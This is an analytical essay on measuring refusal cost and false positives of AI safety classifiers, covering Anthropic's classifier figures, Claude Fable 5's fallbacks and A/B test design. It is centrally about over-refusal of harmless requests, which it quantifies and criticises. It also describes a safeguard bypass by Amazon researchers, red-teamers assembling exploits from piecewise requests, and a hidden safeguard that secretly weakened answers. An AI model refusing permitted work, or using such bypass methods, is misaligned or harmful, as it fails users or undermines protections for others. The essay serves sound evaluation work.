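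The developer should repeat the audit after any change to the classifier, the threshold, the policy or the model. This is especially important for a probe, which reads the internal activity of one model and has to be replaced when the model is. The audit can also improve the next version of the classifier. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by adding wrongly blocked topics to the list of harmless topics, then retraining the classifier.

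### Nineteen extra refusals

Sharma and colleagues measured the increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai's free and Pro plans, so it represents 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's post announcing the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes the increase as not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced a difference that large.

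That description depends on the analysis. Anthropic calculated a separate margin of error for each version of the system, as if the two versions had handled unrelated samples. Suppose the model refused 100 of the 5,000 conversations without the classifiers and 119 with them. If these were two independent samples, the difference would be 0.38 percentage points with a margin of error of ±0.57 points, so the true effect could be zero or a small decrease.

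But both versions were apparently tested on the same conversations. In the chemistry test, the researchers generated the model's replies once, counted its refusals, and then counted the extra conversations that the classifiers blocked. If they did the same here, the classifiers could only add refusals, so they caused all 19 of the additional ones. The remaining uncertainty is how well 5,000 conversations represent the rest of Claude.ai. The 95% interval for the increase is about 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points, well above zero.

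The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers generated a new set of replies for each version. If they did, some conversations could have switched from refusal to answer by chance, and the interval would be wider. Either way, "not statistically significant" doesn't mean that the classifiers had no effect on refusals. If they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse 3,800 more of them.

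The 0.38% figure is also not a false positive rate, because the sample was ordinary traffic and the researchers don't report checking whether the 19 conversations were harmless. Most of them probably were, since few people ask Claude about chemical weapons.

The figure that people usually quote is the lowest of three, and it also covers only the classifiers for chemical weapons. Anthropic used the same methods to build an improved system that also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Sharma and colleagues put its false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic at about 1.74%. An earlier prototype, tuned to be as hard to defeat as possible, refused about 44% of traffic.

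### The 0.05% flag rate

Cunningham and colleagues ran their final design as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries, which they compare with the earlier 0.38%. They also compare the final design with three others, and that comparison is less flattering:

| Design | Refusal rate in production | Refusals per 10 million queries | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation |
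|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 7,300 | 100% |
| Single larger classifier | 0.038% | 3,800 | 150% |
| Two-stage classifier | 0.036% | 3,600 | 27.8% |
| Final design, with probe | 0.050% | 5,000 | 3.5% |

The previous generation has a rate of 0.073% here, not 0.38%. According to an appendix, this row is for the researchers' own implementation of the older design, and each system's rate comes from the first week after its deployment. The 0.073% is therefore not a new measurement of the 2025 classifiers, since the rebuilt version had a stricter target on WildChat, covered more kinds of weapon and guarded a newer model.

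The unit may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues sampled conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues define their flag rate as a share of queries. If conversations averaged five queries and each affected conversation had one block, 0.38% of conversations would be 0.076% of queries. Neither paper gives the average conversation length, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the apparent improvement comes from a change of unit.

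The size of the drop to 0.05% depends heavily on the baseline. It is 87% from 0.38%, 32% from 0.073%, and 97% from 1.74%, the figure for the 2025 system that covered the same kinds of weapon. I put the most weight on the 32%, because at least both numbers come from the same paper and use the same unit.

The final design also refuses more often than the two designs before it. It would refuse about 1,400 more queries per 10 million than the two-stage classifier. That may well be a good trade, because it costs an eighth as much to run and testers found fewer serious weaknesses in it.

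Cunningham and colleagues don't explain the increase, but the probe is a likely cause. They mention that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, and it contributes 55% of the final score for queries that reach the second stage. If the probe is the cause, the extra refusals may mainly affect scientists. The paper gives no figure for this and doesn't break down the production rates by topic.

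Differences in traffic could also be responsible, because the designs guarded different models at different times. The final system's shadow deployment ran through the December holidays, when fewer students and researchers were probably asking about chemistry. The developer could make a fairer comparison by running all four designs in shadow on the same queries, which wouldn't block anyone.

### When a flag rate becomes a false positive rate

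Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the 2026 research for a wider audience, describes the result as a refusal rate of 0.05% "on harmless queries", and describes the older 0.38% the same way. In the underlying papers, both rates were measured on all traffic, and neither paper reports labelling the flagged items to find out which were harmless.

The change in wording barely affects the number. If almost every flag was wrong, the false positive rate is very close to 0.05%. If half were right, it is about 0.025%, so Anthropic may have made its classifier look worse than it is. The bigger problem is that readers will assume somebody checked the flags. Without labels, nobody can tell what the precision was or whether the mistakes came from a few topics that would be easy to fix.

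When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it also said that it had cut false positives by a factor of ten since first describing the classifiers and by a factor of two since releasing Claude Opus 4 that May. These ratios closely match the published refusal rates, since 0.38% is ten times 0.038% and 0.073% is about twice 0.038%. Anthropic didn't say which measurements it had used. If it used these rates, the tenfold improvement has the same problems as the 87% figure, because it compares conversations with queries and one set of weapons with another.

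All these figures are for classifiers that screen for content about weapons of mass destruction, on models from 2025 or earlier. They are a poor guide to systems that also screen for cyberattacks, such as Fable 5's.

### Figures from other companies

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft don't appear to have published a comparable flag rate for live traffic. Kramár and colleagues say their work informed the probes Google now uses with Gemini, but their error rates come from test sets. Their probe flagged 0.7% of coding prompts, which can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.05% because the two companies were looking for different harms in different kinds of traffic. Google does report the rate for harmless security questions separately, which makes its results more informative in that respect.

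When OpenAI introduced a programme to give trusted security professionals wider access to its models, it warned that its safeguards might affect developers and security staff while it calibrated its policies and classifiers, but it did not say how large the effect would be. The programme should reduce false positives for those who join. It could also make false positives harder to measure, because the people most likely to notice a wrongful block would no longer be subject to the standard filter.

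Microsoft leaves much of the auditing to the businesses that use its filters. It tells customers who suspect a false positive to check the context, compare the content with the definitions of the risk categories and severity levels, and adjust the severity settings if the filter was wrong. This process handles mistakes one at a time, after someone has noticed them.

Prompt Shields is a Microsoft filter for messages that try to override a model's instructions. For each request, Microsoft reports separately whether the filter detected an attack and whether it blocked the message. Before turning on blocking, a hospital could set the filter to detect only, record the results for a month, and label a sample to estimate how often it flagged ordinary clinical notes.

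## Claude Fable 5: launching with known false positives and then reducing them

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 knowing that its classifiers would flag many harmless requests, and spent the next three months narrowing the classifiers. It accepted more refusals so that it could release the model earlier, and this tradeoff is unusually well documented because Anthropic published figures at several stages. But the figures use different denominators, and most count fallbacks without showing how many were mistakes.

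### The safety margin

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, with some of the safeguards lifted. Fable 5's classifiers were built to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. For other developers' applications, the API returned a refusal unless the developer had turned on fallback.

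Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the classifiers flagged so many requests. Classifiers make mistakes near the point where harm from a cybersecurity request becomes plausible, so Anthropic also blocks requests that fall short of that point and are probably harmless. It calls this extra range of blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

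The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. If that behaviour falls inside the margin, the attacker gets only something the model could probably have provided safely.

Anthropic later said it had intentionally launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because the alternative was to delay the model for "weeks or months" while it improved the classifiers. At launch, its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, had told Fortune (2026) that the company expected to block some benign requests at first.

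The argument for launching early is strong if the alternative was a delay. A delay would have left users with only Opus 4.8 for weeks or months, while the early launch gave them Fable 5 in most sessions and Opus 4.8 in the rest. A biologist whose questions all fell back to Opus 4.8 was using the same model as before, so the launch left them little worse off.

The case for launching with known false positives looks weaker if Anthropic could have had better classifiers by June. The company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards only in the month before launch. If it had done so earlier, it might have needed a smaller margin. Launching in June is also better than a delay only for the first few months, because the better classifiers would have been ready by then. After that, each harmless request that still falls back is a loss compared with what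 users could have had.

### What users ran into

Users reported fallbacks on résumés, on routine security work and even in a session containing only "hello".

In the "hello" case, the classifiers may have flagged something other than the greeting. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they check everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier conversations, attached files and search results. A greeting could therefore cause a fallback if the model's memory contained notes about a virology course. A reviewer would need to see all of that material to explain the block.

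After a fallback in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback if the flagged request is still in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message first, which is difficult for users who don't know what caused the flag, such as someone who typed "hello".

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's instructions for reporting mistakes, which told users to use a feedback command in Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool), press thumbs-down on the fallback in its other apps, or file an appeal. The thumbs-down is the hardest of these to interpret, because the user might be objecting to the fallback or to Opus 4.8's answer. A follow-up question would show which one the user meant.

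Anthropic also seems to have lost some business because of the fallbacks. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). This is one founder's account, and his customers already want a choice of models.

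### Under 5%, about 8% and nearly 100%

At launch, Anthropic said that its early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. Outside evaluators found much higher rates, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports:

| Who measured it | Denominator | Share refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All Fable 5 sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its Intelligence Index | About 8% |
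| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures are compatible because they cover different mixes of questions. Artificial Analysis combines ten tests, some of which contain many science questions, and those questions caused most of its fallbacks. Vals AI's figure covers only subjects that Fable 5's classifiers were built to catch, which ordinary users ask about much less often.

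The 5% is the share of sessions with at least one flag, whether the flag was correct or mistaken. Some press reports wrongly called it a false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that are flagged. If every session had 20 requests and each affected session had one flag, the false positive rate would be 0.25% even if every flag were a mistake.

Vals AI's scores show how little an average reveals about the people refusals affect most. Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall Vals Index score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. Fable 5 must therefore have refused at least 37.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions, the share Opus 4.8 answered correctly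 in its place.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

One of Fable 5's safeguards, which covered requests to help develop frontier language models, originally worked differently from the rest. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted its description in the model's system card (the safety report published with it). When it received such a request, Fable 5 would not fall back or notify the user. Instead, Anthropic would make the model less effective, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

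Researchers objected, and within two days of the launch Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice. In the statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build than an invisible one because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. The company said an invisible safeguard could also be narrower, with "very few false positives". It warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests until the classifiers improved.

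So the change probably increased the number of false positives, but it also made them much easier to find. Suppose the service handled 10 million requests a day, and the hidden safeguard affected 3,000 of them, including 300 harmless requests that it had wrongly flagged. If the fallback were visible and 2% of those 300 led to a complaint, Anthropic would receive six reports a day, each tied to a specific flag. If the safeguard were hidden, those six users would see only a poor answer and wouldn't know there was anything to appeal. They might press thumbs-down and choose "incorrect", but their ratings would be mixed in with perhaps 50,000 others that day about ordinary mistakes.

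Anthropic could not then have taken a lack of complaints as evidence that the safeguard was accurate. It could still have audited the safeguard by labelling a sample of the affected requests, since its own systems could identify them. But it would have had no help from the users, who could best explain what they were working on.

Hidden interventions distort other feedback too. Once users know the model may deliberately give them weaker answers, they can suspect sabotage whenever it makes an ordinary mistake. Developers comparing Fable 5 with another model would get misleading results, and might conclude that Fable 5 was bad at designing training software.

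The 0.03% figure has the same weakness as the 5% one. If the affected organisations sent 1% of all traffic, about 3% of their requests would have received weakened answers. Anthropic took the whole model offline on 12 June, so the hidden version ran for three days at most.

### Nineteen days offline and a stricter classifier

The US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from accessing either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

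The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic, this was routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin. In the company's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities.

If Anthropic is right, the mistake did little direct harm but led to a large loss for users. Users get Opus 4.8 in a session with a fallback, and during the suspension Claude users had Opus 4.8 at best in every session. Nineteen days of suspension is equivalent to 380 days of fallbacks in 5% of sessions. A developer setting the width of a safety margin therefore has to consider how a government might react to a bypass, as well as what an attacker could do with it.

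Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. The additional false positives were probably a significant problem, because Fable 5 is popular with programmers, who spend much of their time debugging.

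Soon after the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers were supposed to block. The list divides requests into four categories. "Dual use" means that a request could benefit both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Example | Intended result on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test its defences) | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
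| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, or fixing a known vulnerability | Allow |

An auditor could use this list to label flagged requests, with a separate label for deliberate blocks in the third category. Without that separate label, the false positive rate would depend on how each reviewer defines a false positive. Anthropic itself described blocks inside the margin as false positives in June, but in September it defined a false positive as a use that the classifier is "not intended to block".

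### Two different reductions of 85%

Over the following two months, Anthropic announced three large reductions, two of them with the same percentage:

| Announcement | What Anthropic compared | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, July | Cyber interventions on Opus 5 with those on Fable 5 | About 85%, expected from testing |
| Biology update, 7 August | Biology fallbacks on Fable 5 before and after the update | About 85%, in testing |
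| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Cyber interventions per Claude Code session on Fable 5.1 with those under Fable 5's previous safeguards | About 60%, expected on average |

The first figure, the 85% reduction, compares two models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but much worse at exploiting them. Anthropic therefore let Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities and made its classifiers less restrictive in general. The reduction mostly reflects this decision to allow more on a less dangerous model. It doesn't show that the classifiers got better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, and it didn't help people who stayed on Fable 5.

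The August figure reflects a real change to Fable 5. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the written rules for what it should flag and allow. It added detailed exceptions for harmless uses and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to fall back, so professional biologists gained much less than people asking about lab results.

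Anthropic has described this 85% in two ways. In August, it was the reduction in all biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described it as the reduction in how often the safeguards fire on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. These could be very different. Suppose Fable 5 had 1,000 biology fallbacks a day, 700 on elementary questions and 300 on research. Removing 85% of the elementary fallbacks would leave 405 in total, a reduction of about 60%. Removing 85% of all fallbacks would leave 150, so at least 150 of the research requests would have to get through. That would help scientists more but also carry more risk.

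Neither version shows how much the total number of fallbacks fell, because Anthropic hasn't published the share that came from biology. An 85% cut in biology fallbacks would lower the total by 17% if biology made up a fifth of all fallbacks (0.2 × 0.85), and by 42.5% if it made up half. A user who mostly writes software might not notice the update.

By September, Anthropic listed biology among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. A toxicologist's requests can still fall back, but Anthropic's September definition counts those fallbacks as correct because it intends to block that work.

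### Sixty per cent fewer of what?

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic turned to the cyber classifiers. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports the 60% reduction twice, first as fewer false positives and later as fewer interventions per Claude Code session. These differ because interventions include correct blocks. Suppose the old classifiers intervened 1,000 times and 700 of those were mistakes. Cutting the mistakes by 60% would remove 420 interventions, or 42% of the total. To remove 600 interventions, the classifiers would also have to stop making 180 of the 300 correct blocks.

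This may be roughly what happened. Anthropic says the reduction is partly due to a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic had previously meant to block some of those searches, so blocking them was correct under the old policy. Users benefit from the change either way, but the 60% reduction combines the effects of a more permissive policy and a more accurate classifier. To find out whether its classifier has improved, a developer could run the old and new classifiers on the same requests and label every verdict under the new policy.

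The baseline for the comparison is also uncertain. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with the "previous safeguards" on Fable 5, which presumably include the stricter classifier from 30 June. If that classifier had raised interventions from 100 to 130 for the same amount of work, a 60% cut would bring them down to 52, which is 48% below the level at launch.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a better test. Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive. It then measured how many of these sessions each model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Sampling older models' traffic helps because people may have stopped sending Fable 5 the work it kept blocking, and a sample of Fable 5's own traffic would have missed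 them. The main weakness is that a model decided which sessions were defensive, and the published description doesn't report how often people agreed with it.

Anthropic reports this result in its main text only in words and a chart, although it is the closest thing to a false positive rate that the company has published about Fable. Every session in the sample was supposed to be harmless, so every block counts as a mistake.

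The system card also shows that Fable 5.1 itself refuses very little. With the classifiers turned off, it refused none of Anthropic's harmless test requests on sensitive subjects through the API, and 0.34% of them with the instructions used on Claude.ai. Fable 5 refused 0.01% and 0.59%. Test prompts are a poor guide to live rates, but the gap between these rates and those of the classifiers is large enough to suggest that the classifiers cause most of Fable's wrongful refusals. If so, training the model to refuse less would hardly help users.

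Later releases don't always have narrower classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 has biology safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's and doesn't fall back to another model for biology questions. Its more capable successor, Opus 5.5, has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's and sends dual-use requests to Opus 5. A virologist who upgraded from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would therefore see new fallbacks, even if Anthropic's classifiers had become more accurate.

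### What each fallback costs

These announcements all concern the number of fallbacks, but refusal cost also depends on how much users lose from each one. Anthropic reduced that loss in July, with little publicity, when it released Opus 5 and began sending Fable 5's flagged biology requests to it instead of to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 scored 10.2 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's organic chemistry benchmark and 7.7 points higher on protein tasks. A chemist would have had just as many fallbacks the next day but better answers, and a count of fallbacks would not have shown that improvement.

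Cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8, and Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, gives a rough idea of the performance lost. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, and Fable 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, scored 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) treats the 5.1-point gap as performance lost to cyber safeguards on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

That is a reasonable reading, although some of the gap could be random variation between runs. The gap also doesn't show how much a fallback lowers the success rate on a task, because Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks fell back. If 10% did, the success rate on those tasks must have dropped by 51 points, which would mean that a fallback usually ruins the task. If 30% did, it dropped by 17 points, which would mean that Opus 4.8 often finishes the task.

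Agents' Last Exam is more informative, because it has separate pass rates for the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone (22.8%) and those that its safeguards diverted (17.6%). The overall rate was 22.0%, so the fallbacks lowered the average by less than a percentage point. These figures aren't quite consistent, however, because diverting 35% of tasks should give an overall rate of about 21.0%. The evaluators may have calculated them from different sets of tasks.

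Some losses don't appear in pass rates. An agent that changes models halfway through a long task may have to be checked more carefully. The weaker fallback model may also be easier to attack, so switching to it to prevent one kind of harm could expose the user to another. paddo reports that every successful attack in the tests described in Fable 5.1's system card happened on the fallback model.

Anthropic could estimate the loss more directly by sampling harmless requests that fell back and running them on both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in a secure test environment. Reviewers would then compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The two answers to a question about cholesterol might be equally useful, while Fable 5 might fix a difficult bug that Opus 4.8 fails to fix.

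### What the narrower classifiers might miss

Anthropic gave no figure for the harmful requests its classifier might miss after the August biology update. It said only that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content.

Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers got the maximum score on a test set of harmful cyber requests. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show how close they came to missing one. If the test had 500 examples, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5 against an automated attacker that could retry and rewind up to 400 times.

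Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits from Fable 5.1 and never got a complete one from it alone. In four sessions, however, the testers produced one by asking Fable 5.1 for separate pieces, most of them defensive or educational, and using a second, weaker model to finish the attack. Anthropic's policy allowed each request to Fable 5.1, so a standard audit would count no missed harmful requests in these sessions. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce similar results without Fable 5.1's help.

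None of these tests measures how much harmful live traffic the classifiers let through, but a newer Anthropic method could help. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes having Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after it responds. Claude records what kind of harm might be involved, how urgently a person should review the conversation, and whether it refused. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

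Anthropic could apply this to the requests that an update newly allows. Suppose the August update let through 100,000 biology conversations that the old classifier would have blocked, and 20 of them were harmful. Self-assessment would flag about 16 of the 20, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewers could then read those 1,016 conversations instead of all 100,000. Their count would still be too low, partly because the 78% comes from a comparison with another classifier, which also misses some harmful conversations. But Anthropic could compare this estimate of the harm let through with the roughly 99,980 harmless conversations that no longer fell back.

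## Running A/B tests that can detect refusal cost

When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's classifiers, it could count how many fewer requests fell back to a weaker model, but that count doesn't measure what the change did for users. If people used Fable more in September, the cause could have been the new classifiers, a better model or the end of the summer holidays. An A/B test avoids this problem by giving some users the old version and others the new one at the same time. The main difficulty is that refusals affect few users, so a test of ordinary size will usually miss their effect.

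### Assigning users at random

*Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) gives an example of how comparisons without random assignment can mislead. Microsoft found that Office 365 users who saw error messages were less likely to cancel their subscriptions. Heavy users see more errors and are also less likely to cancel, so the errors themselves weren't the reason people stayed. Refusals could look harmless in the same way, because the people who use an assistant most also run into the most refusals. Random assignment avoids this problem by putting similar numbers of heavy users in both groups, or arms, of the experiment.

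The developer should assign users, not individual messages, to the arms of the test and keep each user in the same arm throughout. Otherwise, if the old version refused a request, the user could press "regenerate" and get an answer from the new one. For business customers, it makes sense to assign whole organisations, since an employee whose request was refused might ask a colleague in the other arm to try.

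The two arms should differ in only one component. Replacing a safety classifier comes fairly close to this, because the model behind it stays the same. Retraining the model to refuse less may also change its tone and its ordinary answers, which makes the effect of refusals harder to isolate.

Kohavi and Longbotham recommend running an A/A test, in which both arms get the same version, before the real test. If the system works, about 5% of such tests should show a "significant" difference by chance.

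### Choosing outcomes in advance

A team that checks 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one false effect. It therefore needs to decide before the test which outcome will settle the matter. Each of the usual candidates captures a different part of refusal cost:

| Outcome | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | How often the system declines | Whether the refusals were wrongful, and what each one cost |
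| Ratings | Annoyance among users who rate | Everyone else, and losses that users discover later |
| Side-by-side preference | Which of two replies people like better | What happens to someone who gets only the refusal |
| Task completion | Work left unfinished in the assistant | Whether the user finished it elsewhere, and how long that took |
| Return visits | Business the developer loses | Harm to people who come back anyway |

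None of these directly measures the user's loss. A short survey the next day could get closer by asking users in both arms whether they got what they needed and how long it took. If people who were refused spent 12 minutes on average and people who got an answer spent four, refusals added about eight minutes on average. The survey would miss anyone who didn't reply, including someone in hospital.

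Companies often combine several measures into one criterion for judging A/B tests. Microsoft's search engine Bing, for example, weighs revenue against measures of user experience (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, 2020, ch. 1). A team that looked only at revenue could justify covering the page with advertisements, just as one that looked only at return visits could justify answering requests for bomb instructions. A test of refusals therefore needs to measure harmful answers as well as user benefit, and to set a limit on harmful answers that the new version must not exceed.

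### Limiting harm during the test

As Kireyev pointed out, measuring the cost of all refusals requires answering some forbidden prompts. This is a serious obstacle, but it matters less for wrongful refusals, because the policy already allows those answers. Wrongful refusals are hard to identify in real time, though, since a system that could recognise one wouldn't make it.

A developer can instead test a narrower classifier, after first running it in a shadow deployment. Reviewers label a sample of the requests that the new classifier would stop blocking, and the A/B test goes ahead only if the policy allows nearly all of them. If reviewers check 300 requests and find none harmful, the true share of harmful requests could still be as high as 1%, so they would need to check far more when the requests are about nerve agents.

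Kohavi and Longbotham suggest asking whether the company could release the change to everyone without an experiment. A classifier that stops blocking cholesterol questions would pass this check, but a test that randomly refused people asking about overdoses, to find out what happened to them, would not.

They also advise starting with a small percentage of users to catch serious errors, then moving to an even split, which gives the most precise result. The developer should decide before the test begins what would justify stopping it early. If reviewers find that the old version is refusing people in medical emergencies, the developer should fix that for everyone immediately, even if it ruins the experiment.

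### How many users a test needs

Experimenters commonly aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. This means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a chosen size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. To compare two percentages, the number needed in each arm is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates written as decimals, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level.

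Suppose a new classifier cuts the refusal rate from 0.5% of conversations to 0.4%. Detecting that drop takes about 70,000 conversations per arm (7.85 × (0.004975 + 0.003984) / 0.001²), which a large service could collect in minutes.

The test will often need more conversations than this, because the calculation assumes that conversations are independent and that the grader makes no errors. If each user has five conversations and refusals have a correlation of 0.1 within each user, the test needs 40% more conversations, or about 98,000 per arm. Grading errors can have a larger effect. If the grader catches 90% of refusals and wrongly labels 1% of other replies as refusals, the measured rates would be about 1.45% and 1.36%. Detecting that smaller difference takes about 270,000 conversations per arm.

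Finding out whether refusals drive people away is much harder. Suppose 2% of users get a refusal during the test, and this cuts their return rate the next week from 60% to 55%, while everyone else returns at 60%. The overall return rate drops by 0.1 points (2% of five points), and detecting that drop takes about 3.8 million users per arm.

On a service with 10 million users, a drop of 0.1 percentage points in retention means 10,000 fewer people come back.

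With 70,000 users per arm, this test would have only about a 7% chance of detecting the drop. The team would probably report no significant effect on return visits and conclude that refusals were harmless. But the margin of error on the overall difference would be about half a point, so even a measured difference of zero would be consistent with a 25-point drop among users who were refused. Such mistakes are probably common, since Kohavi and Longbotham cite a review of 115 A/B tests in which most were too small.

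### Comparing only the users who would have been refused

In the example, 98% of users have the same experience in both arms, so including them only adds noise. If the team could compare just the users affected by the change, it would be looking for a difference between 60% and 55%:

| Comparison | Rates | Needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, all conversations | 0.5% and 0.4% | 70,000 conversations |
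| Return rate, all users | 60% and 59.9% | 3.8 million users |
| Return rate, users who would have been refused | 60% and 55% | 1,500 users |

Only one in 50 users qualifies, so the team would have to enrol about 76,000 users per arm to get about 1,500 who qualify. Comparing all users, whether or not they qualify, would require enrolling about 50 times as many.

The saving depends on the size of the effect. If a refusal lowered the return rate by only one percentage point, the test would need about 38,000 affected users per arm, or 1.9 million enrolled.

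The team can easily identify the users whom the old version refused, and the fair comparison is with users in the new arm whom it would have refused. Comparing them with everyone in the new arm would be misleading, because people who send prompts that get refused behave differently anyway. In Kireyev's study, most of the apparent effect of refusals on Koala-13b's users disappeared after adjusting for what they had asked.

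Finding them requires counterfactual logging, which Spotify's *What is Counterfactual Logging?* defines as recording what a system would have shown a user under an alternative version, alongside what it actually showed. For a change of classifier, it works like this:

1. When a user sends a request, both the old and the new classifier check it, whichever arm the user is in.
2. The system records both verdicts but acts only on the one for that user's arm.
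3. The first time the old classifier would refuse and the new one would answer, the user enters the comparison.
4. The team counts return visits and other outcomes from that moment on.

The comparison has to start at the first disagreement, because users in the two arms may behave differently afterwards. A refused user might reword the request three times, while a user who got an answer might ask three new questions. If the team counted every later disagreement separately, it would be comparing different kinds of request.

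The new classifier may also refuse some requests that the old one answered. Users who sent those requests need a separate comparison. If 2% of users gained an answer and 1% lost one, combining the two groups could hide both effects.

The team should check that the comparison includes similar numbers of users from each arm. If users are split evenly, 1,530 in one arm and 1,350 in the other would be a gap so large that chance would produce one at least that size in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. The likely cause would be a logging fault, such as the inactive classifier timing out on long requests.

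Counterfactual logging is harder when the model itself writes the refusals. The system has to generate a reply from both models and have a grader check each one, which roughly doubles the compute required. The conversations also diverge after the first reply, even if neither model refuses, because users respond to different text, so the comparison is most reliable for a user's first message in the test.

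### Slow losses and novelty

Most A/B tests last a few weeks, and some losses take longer to appear. A user whose question about medicines is refused may take health questions elsewhere but keep asking the assistant for recipes, so the return rate would not change.

There is little evidence on how refusals affect trust over time. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, seeing refusals did not significantly change how satisfied participants were with the other replies, but they saw only 18 replies in total. Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress, and 90% followed three or fewer. Some people evidently give up quickly, but those failures weren't safety refusals, and some customers might have left anyway.

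A short test is especially bad at measuring the effect of repeated refusals. A person who is wrongly refused once a month on average, at random times, has about an 8% chance of being wrongly refused two or more times during a two-week test.

Running the test for longer helps, but the team must keep counting the people who leave. Suppose refusals drive away 100 of 1,000 affected users in the first month. An analysis of users still active in the second month would include only the 900 who minded least. The team could also release the new version but leave a small group on the old one for several months. This is hard to justify once the company has good evidence that the old version wrongly refuses people.

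When a company announces that its model refuses less, usage could also be unusually high for a week or two, because some users will come back to try requests it used to decline and others will test how far they can push it.

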